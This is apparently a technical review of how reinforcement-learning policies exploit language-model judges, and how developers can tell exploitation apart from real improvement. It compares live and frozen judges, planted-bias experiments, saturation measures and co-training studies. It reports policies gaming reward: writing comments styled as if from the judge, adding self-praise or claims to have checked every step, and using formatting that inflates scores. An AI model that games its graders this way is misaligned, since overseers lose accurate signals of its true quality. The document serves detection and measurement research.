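Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked this rate across 42 training runs on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training judges stayed frozen and received each problem and solution without the correct answer. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, and kept that threshold fixed.

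The results below are for the smaller policy trained against three judges from one model family. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on answers to 200 held-out problems at the start of training and at step 150. The false-positive rates compare the start with steps 101 to 150.

| Judge size | Accuracy | Acceptance | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 |
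| 3 billion | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.47 |

The acceptance rate alone would have made the policy trained with the smallest judge look perfect, even though more than nine in ten of the policy's answers were wrong. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, average held-out accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value, although Wang notes that the experiment could have missed small gains.

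The false-positive rate could rise without any exploitation. If a policy learns to solve the easy problems, its remaining errors will come from harder ones, where a judge may be easier to mislead. Wang checked for this effect on 324 problems that both policies got wrong in every sample at the start. The judges' susceptibility rose about as much on those problems as on the full set, so a change in the mix of problems does not explain the result.

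The labels need checking as well. In Wang's first runs, the program that extracted final answers required a particular marker. Some policies stopped writing it, so the program counted their correct answers as wrong. A more lenient program fixed most of this. Wang later read 300 answers that the judges had accepted but that were labeled wrong, and found that 17 were correct, 12 of them from one combination of judge and policy. A change in format can therefore look like exploitation even when answers are graded against an answer key.

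The title of Wang's paper refers to a dispute over whether the speed of exploitation depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge or mainly on the judge. To compare judges with different starting points, Wang divided the rise in the false-positive rate by the largest rise possible. For the 3-billion judge in the table, that is (0.86 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.81. The small policy pushed this judge past 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the larger policy needed about 90 steps to do the same to the 7-billion judge. This counts against the relative-capability view, because the judge's advantage over the policy was smaller in the second case.

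The final level of exploitation also tracked the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Judge size did not reliably predict the final level across model families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families levelled off at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 on the same scale. Wang could not formally separate the two views with only 12 combinations, which share judges and policies, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy.

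A live judge's false-positive rate can rise because the judge has changed or because the outputs have. Developers can distinguish these causes by using both the live and frozen judges to score a stored set of known-wrong outputs and a set of wrong outputs from the current policy. The table omits the frozen judge's rate on the stored set because that rate cannot change.

| Cause | Live judge, stored wrong outputs | Live judge, current wrong outputs | Frozen judge, current wrong outputs |
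|---|---|---|---|
| Policy exploits an error from before the freeze | Level | Rises | Rises |
| Policy exploits an error that an update introduced | Level, unless stored outputs contain the trick | Rises | Level |
| Updates make the judge more lenient in general | Rises | Rises | Level |

### When sampling becomes more concentrated

Some gains in accuracy are also easy to mistake for learning. During training, a policy normally samples its answers, so it sometimes produces an unlikely continuation. For evaluation, developers often use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. If training makes a policy's samples more like its greedy answers, accuracy on sampled answers can rise a lot while greedy accuracy stays the same.

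Wang found this in the runs described above. The accuracy of the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, which seemed to contradict the flat accuracy on held-out problems. So Wang tested the step-50 policies on the same held-out problems with both sampled and greedy decoding. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 0.23 and its greedy accuracy by 0.035 (95% interval −0.024 to 0.094). The smaller policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 0.13 and its greedy accuracy by 0.004.

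Most of the improvement came from problems that greedy decoding already solved. On these, the larger policy's share of correct samples rose from 49% to 79%. On problems that greedy decoding got wrong, the share rose from about 12% to 22%. One validity check failed because the starting policies scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower when Wang re-measured them than in the original logs. Wang did not find the cause, but using the logged values instead does not change the conclusion.

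Concentration alone is not a sign of exploitation, because Wang also saw it at step 50 when training with the correct answers as the reward. By step 150, the larger policy trained on correct answers had also gained 0.054 in greedy accuracy, while none of the judge-trained policies had clearly improved. The smaller policy showed no detectable greedy gain even with correct answers as the reward, so its flat accuracy under the judges can't be attributed to the judges alone.

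More accurate samples count as higher true quality, since the judges score those samples, but they don't show that the policy can solve more problems than before. Concentration may also explain part of the rise in false positives, because careless wrong answers that a judge would have rejected become rarer and more polished ones take their place. Running both kinds of decoding at each saved checkpoint takes little compute and shows how much of a change comes from sampling.

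### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

A policy that exploits a judge will write more of whatever features the judge overrates, so those features should become common among the outputs with the highest live scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases in the training reward, which came from two fixed judges. A standard judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever the response contained a chosen feature. The chosen features were particular words, a blessing or similar polite phrase, praise for the response itself, and a specific three-part layout.

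They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical advice, for eight runs in all. The policy learned to exploit the planted feature in six of them. In these runs, the difference between the full reward and the standard judge's score is 0.5 times the share of responses with the feature, so a difference of 0.10 means that one response in five contains it.

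Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to when the difference between the rewards had passed a threshold and the feature was common among responses with nearly the maximum reward. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent date. The dates ranged from step 68, for polite phrases in medical advice, to step 478, for self-praise in instruction following.

The model began exploiting features sooner when they already tended to appear in good responses. On the instruction data, the odds of finding the planted words early in training were slightly higher in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. The three-part layout had an odds ratio of 0.86, and its exploitation began at step 301. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, and its exploitation began at step 478. This is probably because training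 reinforces a feature along with the good work it often accompanies. The tricks learned fastest are therefore harder to spot by reading, since at first they look like part of a good answer.

Comparing outputs from different times helps reveal exploitation. The same study gave several automated detectors the training logs with the standard judge's separate scores removed. A detector that could compare early and late responses and run its own analyses found exploitation in all six runs, and its dates fell outside the plausible ranges by only 11 steps in total. A simpler monitor, which read three examples at each of 16 points without comparing them, missed exploitation in three runs. Giving it the scores did not help. A person should likewise compare high-scoring outputs from before the gap opened with recent ones on the same prompts.

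Some exploits are obvious to anyone who reads the policy's outputs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge. In their comparison runs, where the judge scored solutions directly and no second model criticised them, the policy began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training.

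In other cases the answers look normal. Wang classified 220 wrong mathematics answers that the frozen judges had accepted. Of these, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. In one of the slips, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer 0.82 out of 1. The accepted wrong answers were not unusually long and had no strange wording, so a reader could find the errors only by checking whether each answer was right, not by looking for tricks.

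### Editing a suspected feature

If reading the outputs suggests that some feature is tricking the judge, the next step is to change only that feature and score the outputs again. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, used this test on a 4-billion-parameter policy trained to answer factual questions with GPT-4o as a fixed judge. The judge's prompt contained the correct answer, which should have made the judge hard to fool. On 150 questions from SimpleQA, which was not used in training, the judge marked 31.3% of the policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words.

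Five repeat gradings averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so random variation was not the cause. The policy had adopted a distinctive style, with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections labelled "Key context". Su asked GPT-4o to put several models' answers into a similar structure without changing their content, then had the original judge rescore them.

| Policy and test | Before | After | Change |
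|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | +12.0 |
| Trained on mathematics only, SimpleQA | 3.3% | 14.7% | +11.3 |
| Suspect policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | +10.0 |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | +7.3 |
| Suspect policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | −4.0 |

The gains for the ordinary policies are good evidence that the judge favoured structured answers. The evidence about the suspect policy is weaker. Su argues that its score barely moved because it had already found the style that the judge scored highest. That fits the result on HotpotQA, the question set it had trained on, but on SimpleQA the suspect policy gained 10 points, about as much as the others. When a newer model did the reformatting, the suspect policy lost 1.3 points on SimpleQA while the untrained one gained 14.7, which fits the argument better. The reformatting model could also have made the answers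 more accurate, and the post does not report how often the reformatted answers contained the reference answer.

A more direct test would have removed the headings and the invented context from the suspect policy's answers. To test for exploitation of a live judge, developers should remove the suspected feature from new outputs, add it to old ones, and score every version with both judges. One example is the policy from the previous section that claims, in a paragraph at the end of its answers, to have checked every step. The numbers in this example are invented but start from the same scores as before.

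| | Frozen judge | Live judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outputs as written | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| New outputs without the paragraph | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Old outputs as written | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Old outputs with the paragraph added | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both edits show that the paragraph raises the live judge's score by 0.10 and leaves the frozen judge's score unchanged. The gap was 0.13 larger on new outputs than on old ones, and the paragraph accounts for 0.10 of that increase. If removing the paragraph had also lowered the frozen judge's score by 0.10, the weakness would date from before the freeze and would explain none of the gap.

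The test depends on the edit leaving quality unchanged. Developers can remove a paragraph that merely claims the steps are correct, but one that works through the check may deserve its credit. They should have people compare a sample of the edited outputs with the originals, or confirm that the final answers still match. It also helps to make an unrelated edit of similar length, because a judge may react to any rewriting. If the edit doesn't remove a large part of the gap, either the developer has picked the wrong feature or the cause is something other than a surface trick, such as the plausible arithmetic errors that Wang found.

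### Timing

Abrupt jumps are worth investigating. The policy in Su's case study stayed near its starting accuracy on SimpleQA, roughly 5% as scored by the judge, for about 400 training steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred steps. None of the other 15 runs in the same set of experiments showed a similar jump. The post does not explain why the training curve reached 95% when the final sample of 150 answers scored 31.3%, so the timing of the jump is more trustworthy than the level it reached.

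A jump doesn't prove exploitation, which can also produce a smooth curve. In the planted-feature experiments, most features spread quickly once exploitation had begun, but the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses. That layout was harder for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

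The live judge's update log can help show whether a jump in the live score came from the judge or the policy. If the score jumps at an update, scoring outputs saved just before it with both the old and new judge will show whether the judge changed its scores on the same text. If the score jumps between updates, the judge was constant, so the policy must have changed.

Comparing reward with true accuracy over a whole run can also reveal exploitation. In the direct-judge runs by Kenton and colleagues, the reward on held-out problems kept rising, while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers declined during training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself never changed, so changes in its inputs caused this shift.

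Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of policies optimised against learned reward models. In Wang's judge-trained runs, however, accuracy stayed flat or fell without clearly improving first, because the policies exploited errors that the judges made from the first step. A developer waiting for a peak would have missed this exploitation. Without correct answers, a developer can't see a peak anyway, because the reward curve looks healthy before and after it.

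### From fixed judges to live ones

A live judge is fixed between updates, so the findings above should apply within each interval if it is long enough. Judges in Wang's study reached 0.3 on the susceptibility scale after about 13 to 49 steps on average, depending on the combination, and the planted features took 68 to 478 steps to catch on. A system such as *EvoRS*, which can revise its judge every five steps, would usually change the judge before a policy had exploited a new error to that extent. But a policy can exploit an error that survives successive updates just as it would an error in a fixed judge. Whether errors survive depends on the update data. Correct labels on the policy's latest outputs should remove them over time, whereas labels from the judge's own verdicts can preserve them or, as Zhu and colleagues found with corrupted labels, make them worse.

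The sizes of the gaps in fixed-judge studies do not carry over to live–frozen gaps, because those studies compare a judge with the truth, or with a stand-in for it, and a frozen copy is neither. If CUAJudge had been a live judge and its frozen copy had shared all its weaknesses, the 25 unconfirmed points would have appeared in both scores and the gap would have been zero. The planted-feature experiments come closest to a live–frozen gap, because the full reward has a bias that the standard judge lacks, much as a live judge might acquire a bias that its frozen copy lacks. But the planted bias was present from the first step and never changed, so the policy never had to adapt to a judge that was learning from it.

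Researchers disagree about whether updates help in the long run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Updating the judge might prevent this, but Kenton and colleagues expect it to keep up with more capable policies less well than debate between models, though they did not test this. In Sarr's experiment, occasional updates were considerably better than a frozen judge, but constant updates were no better. No comparable experiment with language models has varied the update schedule while recording live scores, frozen scores and true quality together, so developers have to run these checks on their own checkpoints.

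## Testing for improvement the frozen judge cannot see

If the tests for exploitation don't explain a gap, the policy may have improved in ways that the frozen judge can't detect. Such improvement has little effect on the frozen score, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### How a policy outgrows a judge

Suppose that the frozen judge accepts or rejects each output. Let b be its false-positive rate and d its discrimination, which is its acceptance rate on good outputs minus b. If a share Q of the outputs is good, the frozen judge's mean score is

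F = b + d × Q

Discrimination is therefore the rate at which the frozen score changes with true quality. With b = 0.20 and d = 0.60, an increase in true quality from 0.60 to 0.80 raises the frozen score from 0.56 to 0.68. With b = 0.58 and d = 0.05, the same increase raises it only from 0.61 to 0.62.

Discrimination tends to fall as policies improve, because better policies make errors that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions without seeing those answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model had produced at least one wrong solution to each problem in the comparison, so a difference in the problems doesn't explain the drop. Stronger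 models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, while weaker ones often contradicted themselves.

If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of the correct solutions from both models, its discrimination would be 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger one. These were separate models rather than stages of one training run, but a policy that improved as much during training would presumably cause a similar drop.

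If a policy's errors become too subtle for the judge to catch, the frozen score would rise before flattening at a high level, because missed errors also raise b. Suppose a policy goes from 60% correct to 80% correct while the judge's discrimination falls from 0.63 to 0.12 as above. The frozen score climbs from 0.70 to 0.93, an increase of 0.23 compared with 0.20 in true quality. After that, even a perfect policy would add only 0.02.

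If the frozen score stays flat near 0.60, the judge may not measure whatever has improved, or it may reject good work. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted fewer correct solutions as problems became harder. A policy that learns to solve hard problems will therefore produce more of the correct answers that a judge is most likely to reject.

Some frozen judges fall behind sooner than others. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares frozen and co-trained critics, models that write criticism for an agent to use. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later, which fits the idea that the agent's remaining errors had become subtler. But on a search task, the co-trained critic was already ahead early on.

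### Signs of saturation

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the equal scores of a saturated judge give a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 that people prefer the first response, which is no better than a coin toss. The effect on training is just as clear in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Chu and colleagues use in *J-Zero*. It compares each response with others to the same prompt:

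advantage = (response's score − group's mean score) / (group's standard deviation + a small constant)

If all eight responses in a group score 0.9, or all score 0.3, every advantage is zero, so a judge can saturate at any level. If the scores differ by a tiny random amount, dividing by the standard deviation can turn that noise into a full-sized training signal.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of saturation. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that receive identical scores. The group uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response receives the same score. In the paper's example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%, but the group is not uniform and still provides some training signal.

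Within-prompt score variance measures the same problem for judges with continuous scores, which rarely produce exact ties. In the *EvoRS* writing experiments, the variance was 0.0010 for the fixed task rubric and 0.0025 for the evolving system. More variance is not always better. In roleplay, a baseline that updated only its criteria had a variance of 0.0137, more than twice that of *EvoRS*, yet both criteria-only baselines ended with policies worse than the untrained policy. Li and colleagues therefore also checked whether the scores agreed with blind preference rankings.

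Low variance can arise because the criteria are too general to separate the responses, or because the scoring squeezes different responses into a narrow range. A finer scale may solve the second problem but not the first, and it can reduce ties without improving the judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the tie rate fell in all eight of their settings, but accuracy also fell in all four settings that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Developers should therefore keep the judge's prompt and scale the same when they compare tie rates across checkpoints.

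Ties also become more common when a policy's samples become more alike, in which case equal scores may be correct. A more informative test of a frozen judge is to pair each new output with an old one for the same prompt and count how often the judge ties them. If the tie rate on these pairs rises, the judge is getting worse at telling the two policies apart, or the policies are equally good on more prompts.

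It is also useful to log how quickly a judge saturates. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that keeps the judge model frozen but switches from training the policy to updating the judge's rubric when the scores become uninformative. The average stretch of policy training between rubric updates fell from 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second. The paper presents this as a sign that a better policy saturates each rubric sooner. The switching thresholds also adapted during the run, so they may have contributed to the change.

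None of these measures shows whether quality has risen. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), 443 more prompts had become saturated by step 80, while accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. But Wang's smallest judge also became saturated, while the policy's accuracy fell. Saturation only means that a flat score isn't evidence against improvement.

### J-Zero's evidence for co-training

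*J-Zero* provides the most direct evidence that updating a judge can improve a policy more than keeping the judge frozen. It starts without any training tasks and trains three models in turn. The Challenger writes tasks that the Solver should find difficult, the Solver learns to answer them, and the Judge scores the answers. In the main experiments, the Challenger and Solver started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the Judge started from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters.

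To avoid reinforcing the Judge's own mistakes, Chu and colleagues trained it on pairs whose order they inferred from how they had produced the responses. They used equal numbers of two kinds:

- In role pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- In subtask pairs, the Challenger splits a task into a few simpler parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the answers. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's direct answer to the whole task.

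The subtask pairs are meant to show the Judge answers that are slightly better than the Solver can yet produce in one attempt. To test the labels, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, which played no part in training, to compare the two answers in each pair. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded ties.

Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role labels in the first iteration and about 66% later, when harder tasks had made the two models' answers more similar. Its agreement with the subtask labels started at 21.1%, first passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached about 70 to 80%. Since the Judge trained on equal numbers of role and subtask labels, only about 55% of its labels in the first iteration were right by Claude's verdicts. The order "known by construction" was therefore an assumption that held only once the Solver was good enough at the subtasks.

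Role pairs can also mislead anyone interpreting a live–frozen gap, because they always teach the Judge to prefer the current policy's answers. If the policy has learned a trick, the labels may teach the Judge to reward it. Subtask pairs instead teach the Judge to prefer another answer over the policy's direct one.

The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 3 open-ended ones. In the frozen-judge run, the original Judge supplied the reward throughout.

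| System | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Updated judge, role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Updated judge, subtask pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Full system | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The frozen-judge run stayed close to the full system for three iterations and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving through the tenth. The frozen-judge run ended 1.66 points lower on the checkable benchmarks and 4.44 points lower on the open-ended ones, but it still achieved about 82% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% of its gain on open-ended ones.

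The difference on the checkable benchmarks is good evidence of real improvement, because answer keys and fixed rules determine most of those scores, although a language model also helped check whether mathematical answers were equivalent. The difference is modest, and Chu and colleagues give no error ranges for it. When they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter judge, updating the judge added only 0.56 points on these benchmarks.

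The larger difference on open-ended benchmarks is harder to interpret because other language models graded them. If the updated Judge and the graders favored the same style, the policy could have gained points by adopting it. Policies can also learn to game model-graded benchmarks. However, on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, the Judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the run on hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style. This makes it less likely that the updates merely taught the Judge to reward elaborate writing, but the Judge and the graders could still share other preferences.

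Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the Solver reaching the limit of the frozen judge's ability. But the frozen 3-billion-parameter judge led to an open-ended score of 19.58, well above the 16.37 reached with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge, which complicates this explanation. A judge's particular errors may therefore matter as much as its general ability, and the policy may have exploited some of them. The tie rate or score variance around the third iteration would help distinguish saturation from exploitation, but the paper doesn't report either for the frozen judge.

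*J-Zero* also does not establish that a gap opened between live and frozen judge scores. The ablation compares policies from two training runs, and the paper gives no scores from the original judge for the full system's later outputs. During training, a judge can only reward answers that the policy samples. The original judge may therefore have been unable to guide the policy to better answers, yet still able to score those answers higher when it saw them. Scoring the third and tenth iterations' outputs with the original judge would settle whether it could.

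### Two judges on the same outputs

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, compare two judges on identical outputs whose true reward is known. Their agents shop in WebShop, which gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the customer's requirements. One judge applies a fixed rubric. The other is a program that includes calls to a language model, and they improved it over 20 rounds using labelled attempts to buy clothing. They then froze both judges and used them to guide rewrites of an agent's code for buying other goods.

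This is only similar to a live–frozen gap, because the fixed-rubric judge is not an earlier copy of the evolved judge, and neither judge changed while the agent improved. In an auxiliary comparison, both judges scored the same 500 attempts by each of two agent programs. The mean scores below follow from the errors Teng and colleagues report.

| Agent program | True reward | Fixed-rubric judge | Evolved judge | Gap |
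|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted with the fixed-rubric judge | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.672 | 0.141 |
| Adapted with the evolved judge | 0.737 | 0.508 | 0.688 | 0.180 |

The second program was better than the first by 0.035. The evolved judge correctly scored it higher, by 0.016, while the fixed-rubric judge scored it 0.023 lower, so the gap widened by about 0.04. This shows that a widening gap can accompany real improvement, but a small difference between only two programs is not enough to show that it usually does.

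The evolved judge's main advantage was recognising partial and complete success. For example, one customer asked for a rug of a particular size and colour for under $130. The agent bought a matching rug in the wrong size for $100, which earned a true reward of 0.83. The evolved judge also gave 0.83, whereas the fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and wrongly objected to the price.

The next table breaks down the judges' mean errors for the better program.

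| True outcome | Attempts | Fixed-rubric judge | Evolved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 15 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Partial success | 287 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Complete success | 198 | −0.34 | −0.15 |

The fixed-rubric judge was better at scoring complete failures. These made up only 3% of attempts, so they hardly affected the averages. They would matter much more if an agent learned to produce the kinds of failure that the evolved judge overrates. A developer who finds real improvement should therefore also check for exploitation.

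Teng and colleagues also tested whether the fixed-rubric judge merely used the wrong scale. They used labelled clothing attempts to fit a curve that converted its scores into estimates of true reward. On a separate set of clothing attempts, this correction reduced its average error from 0.158 to 0.149, compared with 0.117 for the evolved judge. On attempts to buy other goods, the correction made almost no difference. Most of the fixed-rubric judge's disadvantage therefore came from how it assessed the purchases, which rescaling can't fix.

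### Checking gains on similar tasks

In a real run, developers can first check whether the current policy does better than the old one on similar tasks with checkable answers. If the training prompts ask for explanations of mathematical arguments, developers can use mathematics problems with known solutions. The tasks should be absent from the policy's and the judge's training data. For fiction or personal advice, there may be no close equivalent, and better results in mathematics would be little evidence of better writing.

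An overall gain shows that the policy improved, but not that the frozen judge missed the improvement. Developers can test for this by having both judges score old and new answers to the same problems, then grouping the problems by which answers were correct. The invented figures below show each judge's average score for the new answer minus its average score for the old one.

| Old and new answers | Frozen judge | Live judge |
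|---|---|---|
| Old wrong, new correct | +0.03 | +0.35 |
| Both wrong | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Old correct, new wrong | −0.02 | −0.30 |

Here the live judge's scores rise when answers become correct and the frozen judge's barely do, as we would expect if the frozen judge were missing a real improvement. If the live judge also scored the new answers 0.35 higher when both old and new were wrong, it would be rewarding something other than correctness. If the frozen judge also scored the newly correct answers 0.35 higher, it would have detected the improvement, and the gap would need another explanation.

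### Comparing the judges on hard pairs

Developers can also measure both judges' accuracy on labelled hard pairs, in which a good response and a worse one look equally convincing. Ties should count as half correct. If the frozen judge picks the better response about half the time and the live judge does so 75% of the time, the live judge can detect differences in quality that the frozen one cannot. If both are close to 50%, a higher live score on the policy's outputs is not evidence of improvement. If both do well, the frozen judge can make these distinctions too. With 200 pairs, the standard error of each judge's accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

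The best source of pairs is the current policy, which often produces both correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. The falling rejection rates found by Zhou and colleagues suggest that pairs from an older policy may be too easy. The live judge should not have been trained on any of the pairs.

If the policy produces too few natural pairs, developers can make pairs by inserting errors into good responses. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 6,000 groups of reasoning traces for mathematics and programming problems. For each good trace, a language model made several flawed versions by changing a small part, such as by dropping a case, using the wrong operation or shifting an index by one. In mathematics, it also had to update the later calculations so that the flawed trace stayed consistent and led to a different answer. Developers who use this method should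 confirm that each edit made the response worse, since the model may fail to insert an error. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the policy's own.

An average over all pairs can hide improvement on the hard ones. The *J-Zero* judge gained 4.8 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs but only 1.3 points overall, and it lost 0.7 points on the easy pairs. The test set should still include some obvious failures, because the evolved judge in *JET* did worse on those.

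### Judging again with help

A third check is to give the frozen judge help and see whether its verdict changes. Suppose it ties an old proof with a new one that the live judge prefers. If the frozen judge prefers the new proof once it has the missing information, the original tie probably reflected a limit of the judge. Three kinds of help are worth trying separately:

- A reference answer helps if the judge can compare answers but can't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues examined correct solutions to hard problems that judges had rejected, they found a mistake in the judge's own reference answer in 39.1% of cases. A correct reference would remove that source of error.
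- More reasoning before the verdict helps if the judge has the skill but doesn't apply it. It may not be enough, because Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models also missed more errors when stronger models had written the solutions.
- The specific point of difference helps if the judge overlooks one step. For example, developers can tell it that the old proof divides by x without considering x = 0, while the new proof covers that case.

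This check works best when the judge is a prompted language model. A reward model that returns only a number, like the one in *J-Zero*, may not be able to use an explanation reliably. Scores the judge gives with this help should also stay out of the frozen judge's record, since they come from a different procedure.

A changed verdict can be misleading because a persuasive but false explanation may sway a weak judge, which may then just repeat the claim that the new proof is better. Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this, since they studied critiques written by the judge itself rather than explanations from outside. They compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, wrote one after it, or wrote none. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, with the clearest advantage for a 3-billion-parameter judge. One possible explanation,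 according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can pull its verdict the wrong way.

Developers can test whether the judge uses the information in explanations by also giving it false ones that are as long and confident as the true ones. If true explanations change its verdict in 60% of pairs and false ones do so in 10%, the judge is probably using the information. If false ones do so in 50% instead, it is mostly deferring to the explanations. Asking the judge again without an explanation shows how many verdicts change by chance.

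Developers can also reduce the risk by asking the judge to compare how the two proofs handle x = 0, without saying that either is wrong. They should use the same wording on pairs with known labels, including some in which the old response is better. If the judge prefers the new response even in those pairs, its changed verdicts are not evidence of improvement.

An unchanged verdict is weak evidence against improvement, because some judgements are too hard for a judge even with help. On the harder mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, judging accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 even as the judges became better at solving problems. A frozen judge that still rates two proofs as tied after reading a correct reference may be unable to follow either proof.

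## Testing for frozen-judge errors on unfamiliar outputs

A gap can also widen because the frozen judge incorrectly scores outputs in an unfamiliar form, whatever their quality. This is a case of distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training data. During a run, the policy may start to write longer answers, change its layout or language, include records of its tool calls (tool traces), or reason in terse notes.

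A frozen judge affected by distribution shift gives low or erratic scores to outputs in an unfamiliar form, and rewriting the same content in a familiar form restores the scores. An outgrown judge, by contrast, tends to give better outputs the same score as old ones, whatever their form.

A frozen judge may keep underrating outputs for longer than a training judge does. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a judge that underrates a model's typical outputs. Training against that judge drives the policy away from those outputs. A frozen copy supplies no reward, so nothing drives the policy away from a form of output that only the frozen copy underrates.

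### Fixed checkers that reject correct answers

The fixed judges discussed in the section on exploitation mostly overrated the policy's outputs, although one judge in the SeekJudge experiments gave lower scores than the scripted checks at the start and end of training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples.

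When three widely used programs accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, they were right more than 99% of the time. But on the most difficult dataset they accepted only about 78% of the correct answers. For example, they can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". One of the programs also missed more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only the stronger models could solve. A policy could therefore increasingly receive too little reward as it improves, though Huang and colleagues compared separate models rather than stages of one run.

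Many of these errors stem from the form of a response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses. It found that 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the response or the answer key as the main cause of these wrongful rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, language-model judges lean towards accepting, but there are exceptions, such as a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

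### Measuring underpayment during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked the errors of two fixed training judges against an answer key. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 5,584 mathematics problems, using a different judge in each run. Both judges were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, and neither had access to the correct answers. The comparison judge's score was the probability that the model assigned to "correct" as its next token. The other judge had an extra component trained to make decisions.

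A judge is calibrated if its scores match the facts on average, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated both judges on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, using the formula

r = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Here p is the judge's raw probability, r is the reward, and σ is again the logistic function. a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them. For the comparison judge, a stayed fixed at 0.718 and b at −0.799, which turns a raw probability of 0.90 into a reward of 0.69.

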